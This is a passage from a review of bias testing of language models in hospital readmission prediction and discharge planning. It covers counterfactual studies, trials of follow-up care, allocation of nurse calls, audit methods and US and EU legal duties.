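A model can pass a counterfactual test and still be less accurate for one group. If it ignores sex completely, changing "man" to "woman" will never alter its answer, but it may miss more readmissions among women if their notes leave out more of their illnesses. ClinicLLM ranked patients above 60 less accurately than younger ones. Editing the stated ages would not have revealed this gap, because finding it requires real outcomes for each group.

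A changed answer isn't always a mistake, either. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged that the answers to 91% of paired questions should not differ, so a difference may be justified in some of the other pairs. For readmission, a sensible standard is the real difference in risk between otherwise similar patients. McGillion and colleagues found an 18% adjusted difference for patients aged 70 or over, so a model that raised its estimate of a surgical patient's risk from 10% to 12% because of age would be about right, but an estimate of 20% would be too high.

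Edits can also create implausible patients. The software in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) puts a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of a medical question. It uses 45 whenever the question doesn't open with an age, even if the case is about a newborn. Changing the age in a discharge note can similarly produce a 25-year-old with dementia who lives in a nursing home. If a model's judgement then changes, the cause may be the contradiction rather than the age itself.

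### Few tests close to discharge

No published study appears to have run a counterfactual test of language models on readmission risk or on the decision to send a patient home. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied the closest prediction task in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would leave hospital within 24 hours, and compared error rates between real groups of patients by race, sex and age instead of editing the records.

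GPT-4 was the fairest model by the study's measures, but its AUC was 0.629, compared with 0.847 for boosted trees trained on the hospital's data. A model that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group, so small gaps in error rates between groups are less impressive in a model this inaccurate. The result would carry over to readmission only if a more accurate model kept those gaps just as small.

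In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing care plans, a task closer to the work that follows when a patient is labelled high-risk. Every plan was for the same invented event, in which a heart patient becomes upset after a nurse fails to insert a needle. The researchers varied the patient's age, sex, income, education and residence, and ran each of the 96 combinations 100 times, so chance variation should largely average out.

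Plans for older patients were 62% more likely to include family support and 33% more likely to include pain management. Sex also made a statistically significant difference. Two experienced cardiology nurses gave a sample of 500 plans an average rating of 4.47 out of 5, so a plan can look good by itself even when it differs from the plan for an otherwise identical patient of another age.

Extra family support may suit many older patients, but the case included no facts about anyone's family. If GPT-4 also relied on age in discharge planning, even when the note described the patient's home, a young patient who lives alone might miss out on help that an old patient with three attentive children would get. The study tested only one case and one model, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would do this.

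Language models' written advice can differ between patients in style as well as content. In *Dr. Bias* (2025), models wrote longer and more complex advice for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The largest gaps in length and readability were about twice as large when patients were grouped by both sex and ethnicity as when they were grouped by ethnicity alone. Splitting patients into more groups tends to increase the largest gap even by chance, so this is weak evidence that the effects of sex and ethnicity compound each other. Such differences would matter in discharge instructions if they made the text harder for some patients to follow.

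### Emergency triage: effects that differ by model

The largest of these tests of patient sex concerns emergency triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently someone needs care. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of short cases built from the records of a Boston emergency department. The two cases in each pair had the same complaint, vital signs and drugs, but differed in the patient's sex and invented first name. The models rated the urgency of each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

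The researchers also ran a "blind" version with the name, sex and age removed. The two cases in a pair should then be word-for-word identical, so any differences between the answers are probably noise. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows the number of pairs per 100 in which the model rated the woman less urgent, minus the number in which it rated the man less urgent.

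| Model | Answers changed by sex and name | Answers changed in the blind version | Net pairs per 100 with the woman rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each changed more than 5% of its answers. They had set 5% in advance as the limit for chance variation, but they measured that variation directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeat answers changed. The blind results suggest that 5% is far too low for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, so the number of changed answers is good evidence of sensitivity to the name or sex only for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano.

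The direction of the changes is better evidence of a sex bias in DeepSeek. When its ratings for the man and the woman differed, it rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, and this ratio fell to 1.00 in the blind version. Gemini's ratio was 1.34. Nemotron rated the man less urgent slightly more often, and the confidence intervals for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano include 1.00, which would mean no difference. So the triage results don't support a general claim that language models underrate the urgency of women's cases.

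Two models tended to rate women as less urgent than men, and in both the gap was largest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 chest pain pairs and the man less urgent in 10. This matches a well-known problem in human care, where women with heart attacks have waited longer and received less thorough workups.

The researchers compared the effect of sex across age groups but didn't edit patients' ages. Gemini leaned against women only from age 45, and most strongly from 65, at 2.13 to 1. DeepSeek leaned most among middle-aged patients, while Mistral and Nemotron showed no clear pattern. An average over all ages could therefore hide a problem among older women, who are a large share of the patients at risk of readmission.

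In the same study, among patients given the same urgency by the same model, the shares of women and men admitted to hospital differed by at most 2.6 percentage points. This may not show that the ratings were equally meaningful for both sexes, because the comparison seems to include the edited cases. If so, the two groups are largely the same visits with different sex labels, which almost guarantees similar admission rates.

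The triage result would apply to readmission only if a model linked sex with need in the conditions that bring patients back, such as heart failure, and if a lower urgency rating went with a lower predicted risk of return. The model would also have to respond to sex in a discharge note of several hundred words as it does in a few lines of text.

### Pain: no clear effect of sex or race

Young and Matthews got a very different result in their November 2026 pain audit. They tested 17 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in 24 configurations that varied settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration assessed patients' pain in six new cases, and most also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian women and men. Some prompts stated these traits directly, while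 others only gave a name.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Women and men did not differ consistently. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did, by a median of half a percentage point.

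The results for opioids are less certain. The largest difference in how often a model offered an opioid was about 10 percentage points, and the data can't rule out somewhat larger gaps. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within individual configurations, and all six favored Black patients. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. For the White male reference patient, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

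Young and Matthews found in their pilot study that two of four models copied the patient's own pain rating whenever the case included it, so the test could not have detected any bias. A readmission test could fail in the same way if the note already contained a LACE score. The model might repeat the risk level that score indicates, whatever the patient's age or sex, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that neither affects its judgement.

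The absence of an effect in these pain cases can't be assumed to carry over to readmission. Differences between the clinician's cases explained 79% to 99% of the variation in a model's pain ratings, which left little room for guesswork. A discharge note is far less conclusive about whether a patient will return, so a model may rely more on assumptions about the kind of person it describes. The audit also provides no evidence about age, because it varied only race and sex.

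### Diagnoses: large differences without a noise floor

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 cases written so that the patient's sex should not affect the first diagnostic steps. For each case, the researchers asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses, ten times with a female patient and ten times with a male patient, and combined each set of ten answers into one list. At a medium randomness setting, the female and male lists contained different diagnoses in 58% of cases for both DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for ChatGPT.

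These percentages probably overstate the effect of sex. The researchers don't describe comparing two sets of ten answers for the same sex, which would show how often the lists differ by chance. Two lists count as a mismatch even if only their fifth items differ. The overlap also shrank as the researchers increased the randomness, which is consistent with chance causing many of the differences. For ChatGPT, it fell from 0.76 to 0.50, where 1 means identical lists.

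*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* separately tested three Chinese models by editing patients' sex or social background. The edits significantly changed the ranking of the correct diagnosis in 58% of cases for Qwen and Baichuan and 26% for Ernie. Sex was the most common influence for Qwen and Baichuan. Ernie's lower rate is another sign that hospitals can't assume different models will behave alike.

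Tests of how language models diagnose patients may have little relevance to readmission, because the main diagnosis is usually settled by discharge. The results would apply if a model treated the recorded diagnosis as doubtful, or inferred an unrecorded illness from the patient's sex and adjusted its risk estimate accordingly.

### Intensive care: editing age, and real gaps in accuracy

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) found that age had the clearest effect on the models' predictions. The researchers took 1,001 notes on intensive care patients, removed everything that happened after admission, and changed the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Eight models then predicted how long each patient would stay in intensive care and whether they would die in hospital.

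All the models tended to predict longer stays for older patients. Sex and ethnicity had smaller average effects, but in some models editing them moved up to 23% of patients into a different length-of-stay category. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted shorter stays for women and longer stays for Black patients. The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to each answer, which are less affected by random variation than a count of changed answers.

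However, the models were bad at the task. Given the full notes, they chose the right one of four equally common categories 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The study therefore shows which way the models lean when they have little evidence, and the lean could be weaker in a model with better evidence. Expecting the same lean in readmission predictions means assuming that models treat old age as a sign of frailty there too. Whether that was a bias would depend on how the added risk compared with the real difference in risk between older and younger patients who are otherwise similar.

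Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also found that an edit has less effect when the note gives more context. Changing a vital sign, such as heart rate, altered the predicted length of stay in 3.4% of full notes but 29.0% of short summaries that listed only a few facts. If age and sex work the same way, they will affect predictions from full discharge notes less than tests on short invented cases suggest.

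In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-32B to predict deaths among 13,546 real patients and compared the share of deaths it missed in each group, which counterfactual tests don't measure. They then added to the prompt a similar earlier patient whom the model had misjudged, along with that patient's true outcome.

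| Group | Deaths missed, basic prompt | Deaths missed, with an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 25.6% |
| Age 18–59 | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Age 60 and over | 32.3% | 29.6% |
| White | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 24.8% |

The gap between the sexes almost disappeared, but partly because the model missed more deaths among women. The gap between Black and White patients closed almost entirely because the model missed more deaths among Black patients. The age gap remained large, at 12.6 percentage points. The model missed a larger share of deaths among older patients, which is surprising because their higher death rate should by itself lower that share. The model may have underestimated their risk.

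The improved results are inconsistent, however. Zhang and colleagues report an overall sensitivity of 85% with the added cases, so the model missed 15% of all deaths. The overall rate can't be that low if the model missed more than 25% among both men and women at the same threshold. The AUC rose from 0.806 to 0.873, slightly above XGBoost's 0.866, but the size of the fairness gain is uncertain until the inconsistency is resolved.

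The method could help predict readmission if a similar earlier patient's outcome were a good guide to the current patient's. That is less likely for readmission than for death, because patients with nearly identical records often differ in whether they return. A hospital would also need labelled outcomes from its own patients to build the collection of cases, which would remove part of the advantage of a model that needs no local training.

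### Prompts can reverse the result

Telling a model to ignore demographics did not reliably work in the triage study. With that instruction, Gemini's bias against women fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's barely changed. The share of answers that changed with the patient's sex and name rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Without repeat runs under the new prompt, it isn't clear whether these two models became more sensitive to sex or just less consistent.

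Asking for step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects in two studies. In the triage study, it made four of the five models change more answers. Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, which suggests a fault in the setup, such as how the software extracted the answers. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 286 cases, each in eight versions that varied the patient's race and sex. Their accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons with a basic prompt and in none with step-by-step reasoning. The models and tasks differ, so neither result necessarily applies to readmission.

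The gender a prompt assigns to a model can also affect its judgement. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, told models that they were female or male, or left their gender unspecified. The diagnoses were mostly stable, but LLaMA-3.1-8B judged the relevance of the patient's gender consistently in only 59% of cases. A hospital would have to test the exact prompt and model version it planned to use, and repeat the test when either changed.

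### Bias in the note itself

Removing age and sex from a prompt guarantees a good result on a counterfactual test, but real patients' notes still contain clues to both. A hysterectomy or a prostate drug reveals a patient's sex, and words such as "retired" and "widowed" suggest an age.

Models can also infer sex from much weaker clues. When Tsintsiper and colleagues removed every reference to patients' sex and made four models guess it, all four labelled every psychiatric patient female and every urology patient male. When the models were allowed to abstain, ChatGPT always did and the others usually did. The forced guesses show that models can still associate a patient with a sex after explicit references are removed, but they don't prove that models use the inferred sex in other answers.

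The wording of a note can convey the writer's attitude toward the patient. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* cites evidence that stigmatizing language in health records varies with patients' race and ethnicity and can influence later care. "Refuses to take tablets" and "could not afford the tablets" may describe the same missed doses but give different impressions of the patient. In one triage audit that Young and Matthews cite, a single sentence of stigmatizing language shifted models' recommendations toward less aggressive treatment. In another, a history of homelessness, psychiatric illness or frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, while stated race did not.

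Frequent visits are among the best predictors of readmission, so a model should raise its risk estimate for a patient with six admissions in a year. It should not change the estimate again because a doctor wrote "frequent flyer" instead of "six admissions". Researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the admissions by keeping the number fixed and changing only the phrase.

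Details with no medical meaning can move a score too. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models for the risk that 50 invented psychiatric patients would need hospital care. They then added as many as 50 facts, such as eye color, favorite sport and whether the patient recycles. GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting point as the list grew, with all four prompts tested. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this shift increased significantly with only one of the four. Some answers explained the changes by, for example, treating a driver's license as a risk and being bilingual as protection, though a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its score.

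The first five facts seemed to have the largest effect, but this may be partly an artefact of how Panda and colleagues measured change. They used the absolute distance from the original score, which starts at zero and rises above zero after almost any rerun. They did not edit age or sex, or test whether some groups' scores moved more than others'. The result would matter for fairness in readmission if models reacted the same way to real notes and if the irrelevant details differed between groups. Both are plausible, since a social history often mentions work, hobbies and family.

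Differences in note length could also bias a model against one group. If older patients with long histories have longer notes, a model that cuts notes short, as NYUTron did, loses more of their information, perhaps including the discharge plan at the end. Newer models can process far more text, but they may still miss an important sentence in a long note. None of these studies measured note length by age or sex, although a hospital could easily do so with its own records.

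## Using language models in discharge planning

A language model can estimate a patient's risk of readmission, draft the discharge summary and instructions, or propose follow-up care and a destination, such as home or a nursing facility. American regulators are still deciding how to regulate such uses. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in August the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and promise of generative AI in patient care.

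### How a biased judgement reaches the patient

A biased risk estimate harms patients by affecting who gets extra help. If a model underestimates older women's risk of readmission, for example, some who will return to the hospital fall below the threshold for a follow-up call from a nurse. They are unlikely to notice, because they don't know that other patients got a call.

A language model can also affect a conventional score by supplying its inputs. In the South African test of LACE, keyword software searched the notes for chronic diseases, and a hospital could use a language model instead. If the model misses heart failure in a patient's long record, the patient's LACE score can be 2 points too low.

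When a language model drafts discharge documents, the main danger is that it leaves something out or words the rest badly. The discharge summary goes to a family doctor who may know little else about the stay. If it omits that the patient lives alone, the doctor may not arrange help. The summary also stays in the record, where another model may use it at the next admission and repeat the mistake.

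Drafting discharge instructions with a language model can disadvantage some groups even if the model treats all patients alike. In TARGET-READ, the Swiss trial described below, nurses corrected discrepancies in the drug lists of 34% of the patients in their program. A model that copied such lists into the instructions unchecked would pass the errors on to patients, probably most often to those who take many drugs.

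A proposal for follow-up or discharge destination affects the patient most directly, because it specifies the patient's care. The GPT-4 nursing plans that changed with a patient's age are an example of such proposals. If a model suggests a nursing facility for an 85-year-old who could manage at home with support, the doctor sees a plausible plan but doesn't see the one the model would have written for a similar 60-year-old.

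Software may also begin to act on such proposals directly. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office that oversees certification of health record software, favors connections that "move beyond read-only interactions". With that access, a language model could book an appointment as well as recommend one, and a clinician might have less chance to catch a bad suggestion.

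### TARGET-READ

Fairer or more accurate predictions help patients only if the care that follows is effective. TARGET-READ, whose protocol Gouveia and colleagues published, tested such care in patients selected using a conventional score. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

Between April 2018 and January 2020, four Swiss teaching hospitals enrolled 1,386 general medical patients with at least 4 points on the simplified HOSPITAL score. The researchers randomly assigned half to the program outlined earlier, in which a nurse prepares patients for discharge and phones them twice afterwards. The preparation included 15 minutes of teaching and a planned visit to the family doctor within a week. Usual care included neither the calls nor a planned visit.

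| Within 30 days | Nurse's program | Usual care | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned readmission or death | 21.0% | 19.3% | +1.7 points (−2.5 to 5.9) |
| Unplanned readmission | 19.3% | 18.1% | +1.3 points (−2.9 to 5.4) |
| Death | 4.6% | 2.6% | +2.0 points (0.1 to 4.0) |

The program did not reduce readmissions or affect emergency visits, costs or patients' satisfaction. The confidence interval includes reductions in unplanned readmissions of up to 2.9 percentage points, or about 16% in relative terms. That is slightly less than the average reduction of about 18% in the pooled analysis of 42 trials.

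The trial's target may have been out of reach. The researchers had planned for a 25% reduction in readmissions or deaths. In the usual care group, 124 patients had an unplanned readmission, so a 25% reduction in readmissions alone would mean preventing 31. If 30% of the readmissions were preventable, as one estimate suggests, a perfect program could have prevented about 37.

The higher number of deaths in the program group, 32 compared with 18, is harder to interpret. It was one of many secondary results, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out nursing home residents, who were slightly more common in that group. Donzé and colleagues consider a direct effect unlikely, partly because, they say, most of these deaths came during a readmission. But in their table, 28 of the 50 patients who died had no unplanned readmission first. Chance could reasonably explain the difference,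 but the result is a reason not to assume that extra care is harmless.

Donzé and colleagues suggest that the nurses may have spotted problems early and sent patients to doctors who then admitted them. On each call, the nurses advised about three in ten patients to see their doctor. Yet the two groups saw their family doctors equally often over the 30 days, so the program may have changed too little. It also offered no home visits or help for families.

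Patients with COPD and those living in nursing homes seemed to do worse with the program. The researchers examined nine patient characteristics, so one or two such findings could arise by chance. Age and sex were not among the nine, so the trial can't show whether the program's effect differed by age or sex. The hospitals excluded 644 people who had cognitive impairment or couldn't consent, a group that probably includes many of the frailest patients.

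### Other trials of extra care

The two earlier trials in high-risk medical patients also found no benefit. In one, Dhalla and colleagues used LACE, a score Dhalla had helped develop, to choose patients for a "virtual ward", a team that looked after them following discharge. In the other, according to Gouveia and colleagues, patients qualified if they had at least one of five risk factors.

Two studies that Donzé and colleagues cite found other benefits. An American trial of a similar program reduced harm from medical care after discharge, but not readmissions. Its patients were at lower risk, with a median of 3 points on the simplified HOSPITAL score. A study of American veterans found fewer deaths within 30 days but no fewer readmissions. It compared participants with similar patients who had not joined the program, rather than assigning patients at random, so the two groups may have differed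 in other ways.

An Australian trial had a much better result. *Transitional care interventions reduce unplanned hospital readmissions in high-risk older adults* covers 222 medical patients aged 65 or over with at least one risk factor. Patients who got home visits and calls from a nurse were 2.6 times less likely to have an unplanned readmission within 28 days, and those who also got an exercise program were 3.6 times less likely. Home visits may achieve more than phone calls. But each of the trial's four groups had only about 55 patients, so a few more or fewer readmissions would have changed these ratios considerably.

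None of these trials tested how patients were chosen. TARGET-READ compared help with no help among patients who had high scores. To find out whether scores are a better way to choose patients than clinicians' judgement, researchers would have to give the same amount of help in every hospital and randomly assign some hospitals to choose by score and others by judgement. A trial of a language model would need the same design.

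### High risk and likely benefit

The benefit of help to a patient is the difference between two risks:

benefit = risk of readmission without help − risk with help

If help lowers every patient's risk by the same proportion, the patients at highest risk benefit most, so a risk score ranks patients correctly by benefit. If the proportion varies, the ranking may be wrong. For example, if a phone call lowers one patient's risk from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 14%, the second patient benefits three times as much despite having the lower risk score.

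A risk score can select patients whom a call may not help, as in TARGET-READ. The simplified HOSPITAL score gives 2 points for active cancer, and 43% of the enrolled patients had active cancer. Cancer was the main diagnosis in 21% of the unplanned readmissions. A call about drugs and appointments may not prevent many of these, although the trial does not identify cancer as a condition that changed the program's effect.

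Hospitals can't tell from ordinary records how much the help benefits an individual patient, because each patient either gets it or doesn't. They can only measure the average difference between similar groups, preferably in a randomized trial. A trial would need about 3,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18% relative reduction from a readmission rate of 19.3%. It would need about four times as many to detect a difference in effect between two equally large age groups, if that difference were as large as the average effect.

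Asking a language model who would benefit does not make up for this lack of data. The model's training text may include evidence that home visits help some people with heart failure, but for most patients its answer would be a guess. That guess could be influenced by assumptions about age or sex, such as that an old patient is beyond help or that a woman will cope because she has family.

### A hundred places for a thousand patients

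Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and its nurses can help 100 of them. The figures below are invented, and the predicted risks are perfectly calibrated.

| Predicted risk | Medical patients | Of whom return | Surgical patients | Of whom return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 85 | 34 | 15 | 6 |
| 20% | 115 | 23 | 85 | 17 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 500 | 25 |
| Total | 400 | 67 | 600 | 48 |

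The hospital could help the 100 patients with the highest scores. It could instead label every patient with a risk of at least 20% as high-risk and help them in order of discharge until the places run out. Or it could divide the places between the services in proportion to their readmissions (roughly 60 to 40) or their discharges (40 to 60), then give each service's places to its highest-scoring patients.

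| Rule | Places, medical / surgical | Returning patients reached, medical / surgical | Returning patients without help, medical / surgical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 scores | 85 / 15 | 34 / 6 | 49% / 88% |
| Threshold of 20%, first come | 67 / 33 | 19 / 8 | 72% / 84% |
| Reserved, 60 to 40 | 60 / 40 | 24 / 11 | 64% / 77% |
| Reserved, 40 to 60 | 40 / 60 | 16 / 15 | 76% / 69% |

Selecting the 100 patients with the highest predicted risk reaches the most returning patients, 40 of 115, but leaves out 42 of the 48 surgical patients who return. If the surgical ward mostly treats injured young men, as the South African trauma service did, the rule also leaves out young men.

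The threshold does worst, because it labels 300 patients high-risk when the hospital can call only 100. An audit of the labels alone would show a false negative rate of only 30%, but 77% of the patients who return get no help, because two thirds of the patients labeled high-risk never receive a call.

Reserving places reduces efficiency somewhat. With the 60 to 40 split, 25 medical patients with a 40% risk of readmission lose their places to 25 surgical patients with a 20% risk. The hospital then reaches five more of the surgical patients who return, but ten fewer of the medical patients who do.

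Whether that is a loss depends on how many readmissions the help prevents. If it prevents 10% in both services, the top 100 rule prevents about 4.0 readmissions a month, compared with 3.5 for the 60 to 40 split and 3.1 for the 40 to 60 split. The order reverses if help prevents only 5% of medical readmissions but 20% of surgical ones, because a nurse can catch an infected wound early but can't do much about failing lungs. The top 100 rule then prevents 2.9 a month, the 60 to 40 split 3.4 and the 40 to 60 split 3.8. If help prevents no readmissions, as TARGET-READ suggests may be true of some programs, the choice of rule doesn't affect how many occur.

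A hospital also can't rank a month's patients before the first of them goes home. With about 33 discharges a day, it could help the three with the highest scores each day, but there might be six people at 40% risk on a Friday and none on a Sunday. A score threshold that selects an average of three patients a day avoids passing over high-risk patients on busy days, if the nurses can spread their calls over the week.

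### The case for using a model

Without a model, a hospital usually relies on clinicians' judgement, but Gouveia and colleagues cite three studies showing that clinicians don't accurately identify high-risk patients. Earlier figures put the AUC of their predictions at 0.50 to 0.58. Even LACE usually does better, so a hospital that has already decided to pay for follow-up calls would probably reach more of the patients who go on to be readmitted if it used a score.

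A model's errors are also easier to examine than a doctor's. A hospital can run last year's discharges through the model and count the readmitted patients it failed to flag, by age, sex and operation. If a doctor picks patients by instinct, there may be no record of why the others were not chosen. This advantage matters little unless the hospital does the count.

The disappointing trials are mainly a reason not to expect fewer readmissions. Drafting with a language model could still be worthwhile if it gave patients clearer instructions or prevented drug errors, and a hospital should judge it by those outcomes. The evidence for using a risk score to trigger calls is weaker, since no trial that used a score to select patients found that the care reduced readmissions.

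### Checks before use

A hospital should first run the model on its own discharges without showing staff the results, as NYU did with NYUTron. It can then calculate the false negative rate and calibration for each age band, sex and main procedure group. It should count only unplanned readmissions.

These rates need confidence intervals, and the width of the intervals depends on how many patients in the group are readmitted. The table is based on the assumption that 10% of patients are readmitted and that the model misses 40% of those readmitted.

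| Readmitted patients in the group | Discharges needed | 95% confidence interval for the FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | 21% to 59% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 35% to 45% |

With 100 readmitted patients in each of two groups, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. Combining categories makes this worse. Five age bands, two sexes and three procedure groups give 30 combinations, so a hospital with 1,000 readmissions a year would average about 33 in each. It makes more sense to check the broad groups first, and then a few combinations chosen in advance, such as women over 80 or young trauma patients.

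Calibration checks must also allow for chance. If a model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 10%, anything from 81 to 119 readmissions is consistent with good calibration. If 140 patients are readmitted, the model understates the group's risk. The hospital should also compare predicted and actual readmissions within ranges of predicted risk, because overestimates in one range can cancel out underestimates in another.

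Reviewers also need to run the counterfactual tests described earlier on a language model, including repeated runs on identical notes. When the model writes text, they have to decide what to compare. For discharge instructions, they could count the appointments, services and warnings in each version, check the reading level, and record the proposed destination.

Good results on these tests would not show that the help works. When there are too few places for everyone, the hospital could test whether it works by choosing at random who receives it among patients with similar scores.

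### Checks during use

Once staff see the model's output, the hospital has to check how they use it. For each patient, it can record the model's suggestion, the clinician's decision, the help the patient received and the outcome. Care can still be unfair when the model is fair, for example if nurses more often remove older patients from the list, or if doctors more often accept the suggestion of a nursing home for women.

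Records of an AI's decisions and of clinicians' reviews show how often the two disagree. In a Medicare program that uses AI to review requests for treatment, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after clinicians had reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health-technology blog. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. This doesn't prove that every reversal was right, and approving treatment is a different task from planning a discharge.

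Calls that prevent readmissions also make the model look less accurate. Giving a small random group usual care instead would avoid this problem. This is easier to justify because patients who received usual care in TARGET-READ did no worse than the others.

The hospital should repeat the checks after each update to the model or prompt, and also at fixed intervals because the patient population changes. Before switching versions, it can run both the old and new ones on a set of past discharges with known outcomes. Hundreds of patients may move on or off the list even if overall accuracy stays the same, and this comparison lets the hospital see which groups they come from.

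### Legal duties in the United States

The main American rule on bias in these tools comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation added section 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Health care providers must not discriminate through their use of these tools, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. They must also take steps to identify and reduce such discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

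Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists the affected provisions, which don't include 92.210, and confirms that the rest remains in force.

The general ban on discrimination covers both LACE and language models, but the duty to look for risky tools applies only to those with inputs that measure a protected trait, such as age or sex. LACE has no such input, so it may fall outside that duty even though its errors differ greatly by age. A language model that reads "82-year-old woman" at the top of a note is much harder to exclude.

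In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact when it unintentionally puts a group at a disadvantage. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence when it investigates intentional discrimination.

The change also affects what a hospital can do about a gap. The new rule deleted a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* by LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group is therefore legally riskier than before. Thresholds by age or sex raise a similar question under Section 1557,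 because they treat patients with the same predicted risk differently. LeadingAge notes that the July change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the change's effect on Section 1557 may still be disputed.

Since January 2025, certified health record systems that offer a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, have had to give users 31 facts about it, including its training data, intended patients and test results. Nonalgorithmic reports that a rule known as HTI-5 removes this requirement on December 28, 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. One of the government's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that hospitals' purchasing and safety teams were the ones who actually read the information.

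HTI-5 is part of a wider cut in regulation. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the rule removes 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises another seven. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and require them again with every update. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so a hospital may have no other independent assessment.

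### Legal duties in Europe

In the European Union, software intended to guide an individual patient's diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, and its maker must show that it is safe and performs as intended. A general writing tool may fall outside these rules if its maker gives it no medical purpose, even if a hospital uses it to write discharge summaries.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. Makers will have to examine their data for bias, and hospitals will have to assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. These duties don't yet apply in late 2026. The original timetable has them starting in August 2027, and the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

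European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. It isn't clear whether not getting a call from a nurse counts as a significant effect, but being refused home care might. The hospital's legal risk is lower if a clinician reviews the model's proposal and has the time and authority to change it.
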